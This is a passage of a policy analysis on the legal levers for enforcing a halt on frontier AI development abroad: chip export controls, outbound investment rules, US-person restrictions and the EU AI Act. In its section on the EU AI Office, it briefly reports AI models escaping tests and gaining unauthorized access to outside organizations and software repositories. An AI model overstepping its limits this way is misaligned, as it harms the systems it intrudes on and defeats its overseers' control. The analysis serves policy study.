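The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. It reportedly made $12 billion worth of deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), and some of the chips may have gone on to China. Renting the chips out in Malaysia was largely legal at the time, but shipping them to China without a licence was not. The two businesses look much the same from outside because both involve a company in Singapore that buys a very large number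 of chips and has Chinese customers.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and American and Singaporean officials then inspected Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry, which was still open in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through its territory to Malaysia.

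At least five months, and possibly more than a year, passed between the start of the investigation and the end of Nvidia's sales. If frontier development were halted, a foreign developer could catch up in that time. Politics may have added to the delay. ABC News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. During a halt, a government that was also negotiating with Beijing would be tempted to hold back for the same reason.

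Nvidia can act faster than the government when it chooses to. A week before the November rule, it imposed a quota on overseas cloud partners under which 51% had to be non-Chinese, Downing reported. After the rule came out, it warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Nvidia is a convenient place to apply pressure because most of the world's data centres depend on it. But it earns more when it sells more chips, so its cooperation can't replace inspection. One of the Senate proposals would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure they stay where they should, which would address smuggling more directly than another licence requirement.

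### China's own chips

Each restriction on American chips makes Huawei's more attractive to Chinese developers. During a halt, it matters less whether China can replace all the chips it would lose than whether it makes enough for one or two developers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output is worth less than 4% of Nvidia's, which suggests that China can't replace them all. But Nvidia supplies most of the world, so the estimate doesn't rule out China making enough for one or two developers.

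In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each performs roughly four fifths as many operations as an H100, so the planned output equals about 475,000 H100s. Used together at 40% of peak speed, these chips could train a 2026 frontier model in about 80 days. Huawei may have missed the target, its chips are split among many customers, and large groups of them may break down more often than Nvidia's. Still, one year's planned production is several times what a single frontier run needs, so even stopping all smuggling and rental would not make such a run impossible in China.

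Controls on memory and chipmaking machines may last longer than controls on finished chips. Huawei's 910C depends on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, which China has struggled to make. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted that memory and extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking machines, many of which come from the Netherlands and Japan. These measures mainly affect how many chips Huawei can make a year or two later, not the chips it has already finished, so they would help a long halt much more than a short one.

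### How well the rules fit a halt

The November rule could slow Chinese developers noticeably. The estimates given earlier put the capacity that China rents abroad at between 23% and somewhat over a third of its computing power. If the rule eliminated all of that capacity and research speed fell in proportion, a developer's speed s in the catch-up formula would drop from 1 to between about 0.62 and 0.77. A developer six months behind would then need roughly eight to ten months to reach the frozen frontier instead of six, a delay of two to four months.

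That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models abroad, so the largest developers may lose more than the national average. But they could lose less if they moved less important work off their chips at home and used those chips for training. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, so the rule is having some effect on the market.

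Timing is a bigger problem. The 90-day grace period is as long as the most pessimistic estimate of the starting gap, and in that time Tencent's 15,000 chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A government could leave out the grace period, but it would still have to rely on data-centre owners to disconnect their customers. An owner with a five-year lease to a Chinese customer might rather lose future deliveries than lose that customer now.

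If American developers stopped training under a halt, they would need fewer new chips, and Nvidia would look for other buyers. The January policy provides an accidental safeguard by tying sales to China to sales in the United States, so lower American purchases would hold down the Chinese quota. No comparable rule limits sales to France or Japan.

The main mismatch between these rules and a halt is that the rules restrict developers in some countries but not others. In the invented case, the November rule limits what the Hangzhou developer can rent, while the Paris company and the London laboratory can go on buying and renting as before. A halted American developer can also still buy chips for Malaysia or Singapore without the new licence. Exports to Norway need no licence, but exports to the United Arab Emirates already did, so Washington has more control over chips bound for Abu Dhabi than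 over chips bound for Narvik.

BIS could write a rule better suited to a halt by making the licence depend on the training run instead of the customer's headquarters. Any data centre would then need permission to supply more than a set amount of computing power for training a covered model, whether the customer was based in Hangzhou, Paris or San Francisco. The new rule could keep the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope, the provision on later changes of use and the definition of linked data centres. Its threshold could be higher, since a halt concerns training runs of 10^26 operations or more.

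Such a rule would give Washington a veto over frontier training in allied countries. The AI Diffusion Rule claimed less authority than that and lasted four months. China's reaction would also matter. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS filed the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A rule that applied to every developer, including American ones, would be harder for Beijing to dismiss as an attempt to hold China back.

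## Using investment and US-person rules

US chip rules reach foreign developers by controlling goods. The government can also regulate Americans anywhere in the world, including a fund that buys shares in the Hangzhou developer or an engineer who takes a job there. The Treasury Department regulates the investments, and BIS regulates some of the work. Both focus on China and a few other adversaries, although American money and staff probably matter more to a developer in Paris than to one in Hangzhou.

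### The outbound investment programme

Many governments screen foreign investment. Since 2 January 2025, the US Treasury has also restricted American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, chips and quantum computing. The Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) applies to US persons, including anyone physically in the United States. According to the law firm Foley Hoag, a foreign company doesn't become a US person merely because it has an American subsidiary or staff. But an American parent must take "all reasonable steps" to stop a foreign company it controls from making a deal that the rule would forbid a US person to make. In the invented case, the American owner would have to take those steps to stop its London laboratory from buying a stake in the Hangzhou developer.

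The rule covers share purchases, debt that converts into shares, loans that give the lender a board seat or a share of profits, joint ventures anywhere in the world, and new operations in China that will develop the listed technologies. An investor's obligations depend on what the Chinese company develops. The table compares the current rule with a replacement that the Treasury proposed in October 2026.

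| AI system the Chinese company develops | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Ban | Ban |
| Trained with more than 10^24, mainly on biological sequence data | Ban | Ban |
| Intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Ban | Ban |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations | Report | Ban |
| Intended for cybersecurity or for controlling robots | Report | Ban |
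| Any other | Nothing | Ban |

A 2026 frontier model takes about 1.3 × 10^27 operations to train, 130 times the present limit of 10^25 for a ban, so the rule already forbids most private investment in a Chinese developer that trains anything comparable. The rule is less reliable for efficient developers. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, which is about 4 × 10^24 operations, assuming the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. An American fund investing in DeepSeek because of V3 would only have had to report the deal, unless DeepSeek intended the model for one of the banned uses.

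Reports are due within 30 days after a deal closes, by which time the money has moved. But the Treasury can fine an investor twice the value of a banned deal and force it to sell the stake, and a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison. Investors can't protect themselves by not asking, because the rule treats them as knowing whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed.

The largest exception is for shares that trade on an exchange. The Chinese developer Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Americans may buy its shares there even though the company is on the BIS Entity List. Buying shares from another investor gives Zhipu no new money, but a higher share price lets it raise more the next time it issues shares.

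### The COINS Act and the October proposal

The programme began as a presidential order under emergency powers, which a later president could have revoked. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, signed on 18 December 2025, put it into statute. According to the law firm Steptoe, the act expands the list of countries of concern from China alone to six, adding Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the listed technologies and lets the Treasury add others that help those countries' armed forces or intelligence services. Adding the five countries makes little practical difference, since American sanctions already keep most investors out of them.

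The Treasury must issue new regulations by 13 March 2027, and the present rule applies until they take effect. It published its proposal on 22 October and is taking comments until 7 December. The proposal names only five countries, leaving out Venezuela, and would not apply to past deals, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the proposal would ban investment in a covered company that develops any AI system (a "super intelligence system" in the text).

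Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to the technology moving too fast for any single compute figure to keep up. Any halt that uses a training threshold will face the same problem. The Treasury could solve it by banning all investment in Chinese AI, because it is willing to block harmless investments along with dangerous ones. A halt on frontier development still needs a line between the frontier and everything else, so its drafters would have to give someone the power to move the threshold quickly.

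The flat ban would also reduce the information the government receives, because Americans who may not invest in Chinese AI companies at all would have far fewer AI deals to report. The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications of AI and chip investments in about 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Each notification describes the Chinese company, its owners and its known customers.

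News accounts differ on the effect of a $50,000 minimum in the proposal. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that smaller investments would fall outside the rule, while *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes them as exempt only from the duty to report. The difference hardly matters for frontier developers, who raise far larger amounts.

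The new definition of a Chinese company matters more. The American venture firm Benchmark invested in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that later moved to Singapore, and Rhodium Group describes how the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the deal. Under the proposal, a company would count as Chinese, wherever it was registered, if its main business activities were in China or a Chinese person could direct its management. A halt would need a similar test for American developers. Otherwise, a developer could reincorporate in Singapore and continue under the same managers.

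According to Steptoe, the COINS Act also orders the Treasury to set up a formal process for finding banned and unreported deals, and provides money and staff for the work.

None of this stops an American fund from financing the Paris company during a halt. Steptoe describes a power to add technologies to the programme but none to add countries, so the Treasury probably could not extend it to France. The president could turn to emergency economic powers again, but the statute requires an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. In the invented case the dangerous model is American, so the president would have to base the emergency on what foreign developers were about to build.

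### The export rule on helping foreigners

Most export rules apply to items that cross a border, but Section 744.6 of the export regulations applies to help given by US persons, and it can apply even when no American goods or technology are involved. Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration* explains that Congress directed the president to control US persons' assistance, anywhere in the world, with nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons. BIS widened the rule in March 2021, according to BCLP's *Don’t forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons* (2024), and it now also covers help for the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries.

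eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* defines support broadly. It includes "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist one of the listed activities, so a job can be a violation by itself. Training AI models, however, is not a listed activity.

The section did not cover advanced chips either until October 2022, when BIS brought them in without waiting for Congress. It lets BIS notify US persons, individually or publicly, that an activity "could involve" support for a listed purpose and needs a licence. BIS used this power to announce that shipping equipment to China's most advanced chip factories, or servicing it there, could support weapons of mass destruction.

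Companies reacted within days. The American equipment makers Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials withdrew staff from YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory. The Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told its American engineers to stop developing components and machines. Some people later gave up their American citizenship to keep their jobs, including Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC.

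The reaction was broader than the rule required. BIS said the restriction applied to people who authorize shipments, deliver equipment or service it, not to clerical staff. It later exempted individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or listed allied countries, unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake. A notice that alarms employers can therefore have a large immediate effect that partly fades after lawyers review the notice.

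It is hard to separate the effect of the staff departures on China from that of later controls. YMTC kept making chips, but BIS put it on the Entity List two months later, and the Netherlands and Japan then tightened their own controls on equipment. The precedent also applies poorly to AI. Chinese factories needed American engineers because they ran American machines that only the manufacturer knew how to maintain, whereas a Hangzhou laboratory that designs and trains its own models does not depend on American staff in this way.

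### Whether an American could join a foreign laboratory

Suppose a halt stops the work of a researcher in California who is an American citizen, and the Paris company and the Hangzhou developer both offer her a job.

The investment rule would not stop her from accepting either one. It regulates transactions rather than employment, and it expressly allows an employee to receive shares in a Chinese company as pay. It could affect her later if she became an executive and approved an investment that the rule forbids Americans to make. It would also apply if she founded an AI company in China.

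The export rule might stop a US person from taking a job at an AI laboratory in Hangzhou. She would need a licence if she knew that her work might benefit Chinese military intelligence. BIS could warn her, or every US person at once, that working at that laboratory could provide such a benefit, repeating the method it used in October 2022. But a court might find the evidence weak if the laboratory mostly sells a chatbot.

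BIS would have a much weaker case against the Paris job. France is not on the list of countries covered by the military-intelligence restrictions. The ban on supporting biological weapons applies worldwide, but a company that trains a general model is not running a weapons programme just because the model could help someone who is running one. If BIS copied the exemptions from the chip rule, anyone working for a French company would be exempt.

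A government that wanted to stop her from going to Paris would therefore need new authority. The smallest change would be for Congress to add covered AI training to the activities that the export control statute already requires the president to restrict. The existing definition of support would then cover employment, financing and advice. *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, already applies these rules to US persons "wherever located", which should overcome the presumption that American statutes apply only within the United States. The drafters would have to leave out the exemption for allied companies. They would probably want licences for safety research, and they could expect a free-speech challenge if the ban covered discussing published work.

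Even that law would miss many frontier laboratory staff, because the laboratories employ large numbers of foreigners on temporary visas. A French researcher without a green card is subject to the rules in San Francisco but generally stops being a US person when she leaves the country. She can then take her knowledge to the Paris job without anyone's permission, while the law would still restrict her colleagues who are US citizens.

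### What withdrawing American money would do

American investors were once important to Chinese AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted 401 deals with American participants between 2015 and 2021. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in that period, though the $40.2 billion includes money from the Americans' co-investors.

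Most of the decline in American venture investment in China came before the US rules on outbound investment. According to the data company PitchBook, this investment fell from $32.9 billion across all industries in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022. President Biden signed the order restricting outbound investment in August 2023, and the ban took effect 17 months later. Beijing's crackdown on its technology companies, its Covid lockdowns and the difficulty of listing Chinese companies in New York had already made such investments less attractive. Congress had also been debating restrictions since 2021, so some investors may have left early because they expected a rule.

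The effect of the rule itself is harder to measure, because little investment remained for it to stop. The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country’s AI Prowess Rises* reports that American venture capitalists have sharply cut their investments in Chinese start-ups, yet many still spend weeks in China meeting founders. Their visits suggest that some would invest again if they could. The rule may therefore matter more for keeping investment from returning, now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, than for driving it out.

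Chinese developers have meanwhile found other investors. AI companies in China raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). That is more than the American-backed deals raised in seven years. DeepSeek developed within a Chinese hedge fund and did not need venture capital.

The Treasury answers that American investors also bring "intangible benefits", such as managerial help and introductions. Research on venture capital gives this some support. *Whom You Know Matters* (Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu, 2007) found that companies whose investors had better networks were more likely to survive to another funding round and to be sold or listed on a stock market. Better-connected investors may simply pick better companies, but *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein,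 Giroud and Townsend, 2016) addressed this problem by studying what happened when a new airline route made it quicker for investors to visit a company they already partly owned. The companies went on to produce about 3% more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

Both studies concern American start-ups, and the gains in the second are small. Moonshot, which is backed by Alibaba and others, has less to learn from a Californian investor than a ten-person company does. Contacts in Silicon Valley might still help it hire staff from halted laboratories, but a ban on buying shares would not stop an investor from meeting the founders socially.

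An investment ban would therefore do little to slow the Hangzhou developer during a halt of a year or less. It already has the money it needs for the year, but it is short of chips, which extra dollars can't easily buy under the export rules. The Paris company is more exposed. Mistral, its nearest real equivalent, raised its first large rounds from the American venture firms Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz, and a European developer that wanted to overtake halted American rivals would probably need several billion dollars more. American law does not currently restrict that investment.

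## Using market access under the EU AI Act

The European Commission regulates the Paris company regardless of who finances it, and also regulates the developers in San Francisco and Hangzhou if they offer their models in the European Union. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission take a model off the EU market, and the Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. The Act contains no power to halt AI development.

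### How the Act reaches developers abroad

The Act regulates "providers", meaning companies that develop a model and offer it under their own name. Article 2 covers every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the definition reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, a company does this when it first makes the model available there. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, but it can be free. The EU therefore regulates foreign developers based on what they supply in its territory, without relying on the weaker argument that their conduct abroad has effects in the EU.

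A model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations, according to the European Commission's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, far fewer than a 2026 frontier model takes. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as its number of users, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). DeepSeek's V3, trained with roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, would have needed such a designation for the heavier duties to apply.

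A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. If the model is not an exception, the provider must test it, including by simulated attack, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence and loss of control among the systemic risks, so the Act covers a model that can attack hospitals.

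A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before launching a model there. The representative keeps the technical documents, deals with the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) and must resign if the provider appears to be breaking the rules. Officials therefore have someone in the EU to contact, but there may be no assets there for them to seize.

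In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the rules on high-risk uses but leaving the duties on general-purpose models in place. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, EUbusiness notes. The frontier models of 2026 are too new to qualify for this later deadline.

### One finding, from alert to order

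Suppose the San Francisco company already sells its new model in the EU when a European researcher finds that the model can attack a hospital network on its own. The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert. A company that builds products on the model can complain, and the developer's own staff can use a confidential whistleblower channel. National regulators can ask the Commission to act, but under Article 88 only the Commission can enforce the rules on models. A US government that had ordered a halt would have no formal role in the procedure, though it could share what it knows.

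The AI Office can then demand documents and, after consulting a board of member-state representatives, test the model. The procedural regulation *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did. American testers working under Executive Order 14409 can see only what a developer volunteers to show them.

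If the tests confirm the finding, Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that the provider reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but a request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model only has to be necessary and appropriate. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request.

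| Step | Time the rules allow | What the developer can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Set in each request | The deadline |
| Evaluation of the model | Set in the decision demanding access | The independence of outside experts, and the decision itself |
| Emergency ban from the market | No minimum | Whether the case is urgent and an infringement likely |
| Ordinary restriction, withdrawal or recall | Normally at least 10 working days to respond | Whether the measure is necessary |
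| Fine | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings | The findings and the amount |

The procedural regulation's emergency ban lets the Commission keep a model off the market when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points at first sight to an infringement. A developer that sells a model able to attack hospitals has probably failed in its duty to reduce systemic risks, so the Commission should easily find an infringement to cite, even though a dangerous capability does not in itself infringe the Act.

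A developer would have a better chance if it argued that the Commission had no authority to give itself this power. The Commission wrote the procedural regulation under two articles of the Act that let it set the procedure for evaluations and fines, and neither obviously authorizes an emergency ban. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only lets it do so sooner. It doesn't appear to have used the power yet, so the courts have not had to rule on the question.

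As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows, the Act borrows from the EU's general rules on unsafe products, which give a company the right to respond before officials impose an ordinary restriction. In an emergency, officials can act first and hear the company afterwards. A developer has two months to challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force during the challenge unless a judge suspends it. The Commission has no deadline for finishing the process. An emergency ban could in principle come within days of the finding and an ordinary restriction would probably take months, whereas the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes in its June letter.

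The San Francisco company would probably obey. It has European customers to lose, and it can block their access to a hosted model within hours. It also faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If its turnover were €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If the Hangzhou developer's turnover were €200 million, its maximum fine would be €15 million, because 3% would be only €6 million. The EU might be unable to collect even that if the developer had no assets there.

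The July amendments gave the AI Office stronger tools against AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) when the same company makes both the product and the underlying model. The office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Its officials can also enter and seal business premises "located in the Union", which could include a developer's Dublin office but not its data centre in Texas. For now these tools have limited use in a halt, since the Act's main safety rules for such products cover high-risk uses and don't apply until December 2027.

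### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked more than 30 companies how they protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

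The office had something more serious to investigate after models broke out of tests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic over a recent model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office sent both companies requests for information after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

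The office had learned of some incidents late. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU found out about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, Yicai reported. The EU also admitted that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. A halt triggered by developers' reports of their own incidents could come late or not at all.

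On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the office did not appear to have done so or to have fined a model provider. It may lack the staff. Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, and Benifei says the office needs more money, expertise and political support.

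In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss pacing, but a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. That may be true for models on sale in Europe, though a pause would also have to cover models that are not on sale anywhere.

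### Training a model for other markets

The Act probably cannot stop a company in California from training a model that it doesn't offer in the EU. The company hasn't placed that model on the EU market, and Article 2 separately excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market.

Yet the Commission told Soares that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The two positions are compatible if bringing a model to the EU market triggers the duties, which then cover how the company trained it. On that reading, a developer would have to manage the risks from the first day of training only if it planned to sell the model in the EU.

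The Commission's guidelines also treat a company's later work on its own model as part of that model's lifecycle. If Moonshot's K3 was on the EU market, the Act arguably covered the further training that produced K3.1 Pro, even before anyone outside the company could use the new version. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but on this reading the EU has more power over upgrades to models already on its market than over new models.

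Article 93 does not mention stopping training, even for a model on the EU market. The Commission could try to present a training pause as a way to reduce risk. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, wants regulators to clarify which measures they could require, and suggests cutting off internet access until a safety problem is fixed. A court would probably accept such a cutoff more readily than a worldwide stop to training. The Commission would also struggle to justify withdrawing one model on the grounds that its developer is training another, since the article concerns the model that poses the risk. Pandit points out that a provider can also say it has shut down the offending model and is now using a different one.

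### Internal use, withdrawal and open weights

The hardest case is a model that stays inside the company. Under the Act's preamble, the duties should not apply to a provider's own model if it serves purely internal processes, is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Anthropic's models write most of the company's code, but this seems a weak argument for calling them essential to what it sells, because customers could keep using the finished product if the internal model disappeared. The condition about people's rights is a more promising basis for applying the duties when a model breaks into outside computers, at least if those computers store personal data.

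*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree for this reason about whether the Act covers the recent incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing. Benifei believes the office has the powers it needs, but even he described the final step as restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market". A government that wants to halt internal use should therefore not count on the Act.

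A developer could also leave the EU. The Commission could still fine it for earlier infringements, generally for five years, but would have little power over what it did next. If the company with a turnover of €20 billion earned a fifth of it in the EU, leaving would cost it €4 billion a year in revenue, while the maximum fine would be €600 million. It would do better to stay and comply, and it might apply the EU's rules worldwide to avoid running two versions. But if the EU found a way to make market access conditional on stopping frontier training everywhere, the company might give up that revenue to continue training.

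European companies might keep using the model after its developer left the EU market. Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and a European company builds the model into a product for sale there, that company takes over the provider's duties. The Commission could then act against a company based in the EU, though that company would know little about how the model was trained.

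The Act covers open-weight models, but its remedies mostly can't reach them. It exempts open-source providers from some paperwork and from appointing a representative, but not for systemic-risk models. Under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for download counts as placing it on the market. The Hangzhou developer therefore comes under EU law as soon as it publishes a frontier model for Europeans to download. It could object that releasing weights for free is not a commercial activity, but that objection would be weak if it also sells access to the same model.

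The Commission could then order the developer to withdraw the weights, and the developer could delete its own page. Copies would remain on other people's machines, and Article 93 gives the Commission no power over the sites that host them. The order would need to come before publication, when the Commission has the least power over the developer under the Act.

Moonshot's last release shows how little time there might be to restrict a model before its weights are public. The company published the weights of K3.1 Pro only 12 days after it began selling access. A developer normally gets ten working days, or about two weeks, to respond to a planned restriction, so only an emergency ban would have been fast enough, even if Europeans could buy access from the first day. The AI Office would also have needed to finish its tests in the first few days or to have seen the model beforehand.

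### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has a wider reach on paper than the EU AI Act. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so it might cover a developer that does not offer its model there. Large foreign AI companies must appoint a representative in the country. The safety duties apply to the most advanced systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of these systems must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry.

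The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, which seems closer to a halt than anything in Article 93. But the maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. That sum would be negligible to a frontier developer, so compliance with a Korean order would depend on the company's wish to keep its Korean customers and stay on good terms with the government.

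## Whether one jurisdiction's AI rules become global defaults

A developer that sells in Europe or South Korea has to follow the AI rules there, and may find it simpler to follow them everywhere. Other governments may also copy the rules. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this spread the Brussels effect. If a halt spread in the same way, the government that imposed it would need much less power over foreign developers. But AI rules have so far spread less than forecasters expected in 2022, and the ones that did spread cost companies far less than a halt would.

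### Bradford's five conditions

A single jurisdiction can set rules for the whole world only if five conditions hold at once, according to *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014). One is that its market must be large compared with what a company sells elsewhere. For example, an EU directive on scrapping old cars influenced Korean and Japanese carmakers, which sold many cars in Europe, but hardly affected American ones, which sold almost none there.

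The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning expert officials who can punish companies or shut them out of the market, and it needs the political will to write strict rules. Companies tend to follow the strictest rule everywhere because doing so usually satisfies the laxer ones too.

To become a global default, a rule must also apply to something that can't easily leave the jurisdiction. Consumers stay in Europe however strictly the EU regulates what they buy. Money moves more easily, so an EU tax on financial transactions could send trading to other financial centres.

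Finally, varying the product or conduct by region must cost a company more than following the strict rule everywhere. Sometimes the law rules out variation. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. Both companies were American and US authorities had cleared the deal, but the companies couldn't merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the decision ended the deal worldwide. In other cases the obstacle is cost. Dow Chemical applied the EU's chemicals rules to all its products, wherever it sold them. Technical obstacles can also prevent variation, but they may not last, because companies have a reason to invent ways of separating their markets. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) adds that some companies could vary their products but prefer a single standard for the sake of their reputation.

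Bradford calls the effect de facto when companies voluntarily follow a foreign rule worldwide. Companies that have paid to comply may then lobby their own governments to impose the same rule on local competitors, which is one way it enters other countries' law (the de jure effect). Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* also counts the direct application of EU law to foreign companies as a Brussels effect, but that is ordinary legal reach. A San Francisco company that follows the AI Act for its European customers is only obeying the law, and the spread that matters here starts when it also follows the Act for customers in Ohio, where it doesn't have to.

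The two effects also differ in speed. A company can change its worldwide practice in weeks, but Brazil's data protection law took effect in 2020, four years after the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If a legislature took that long to copy a halt, a foreign developer three to eight months behind the frontier would catch up long before then.

### Cookie banners in ten countries

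Data protection is the usual example of the Brussels effect, and *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) measured how far the effect goes. In January 2025, the researchers used software to visit the 525 most popular .com websites from servers in ten countries, two of them in the EU (Germany and Spain). For each site, the software recorded 60 seconds of connections to companies that track users and took a screenshot, which the researchers checked for a cookie banner. They compared the 420 sites that loaded properly in all ten countries.

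Of these, 119 showed a banner in every country and 97 showed none anywhere. Another 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. Visitors in those two countries encountered an average of 4.8 trackers per site, against 9.7 for visitors elsewhere. If the sites had applied EU rules worldwide, the two averages would have been about the same. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects people in Europe and does little for anyone else. Many companies seem to have extended the inexpensive banner to other countries, but not the reduction in tracking, which costs them advertising money.

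The study, which Google funded, can't prove that the law caused these differences. Some sites may show banners everywhere because other countries also require some form of notice. The software never clicked on a banner, and not clicking counts as a refusal in Germany but leaves tracking on in California.

South Korea's results show that a copied law can achieve little. Like the EU, South Korea requires consent before tracking, yet 76% of its most popular local sites connected to at least one tracker, and under 2% showed a banner. The researchers attribute much of the difference between countries to enforcement. EU authorities had issued 833 fines, totaling about €3 billion, to companies that processed data without a sufficient legal basis.

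Apple made a much larger change only in the EU. In March 2024 it began letting iPhone users there install apps from rival stores, because the EU's Digital Markets Act required it. Apple used customers' location and account details to decide who qualified, and kept rival stores off iPhones elsewhere. Users in Japan got a similar choice in December 2025, but only after Japan passed its own law. The EU had a large market, a strict rule and officials to enforce it, but Apple could separate its customers by region and earned commission where it kept rival stores out.

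### The 2022 forecast and what followed

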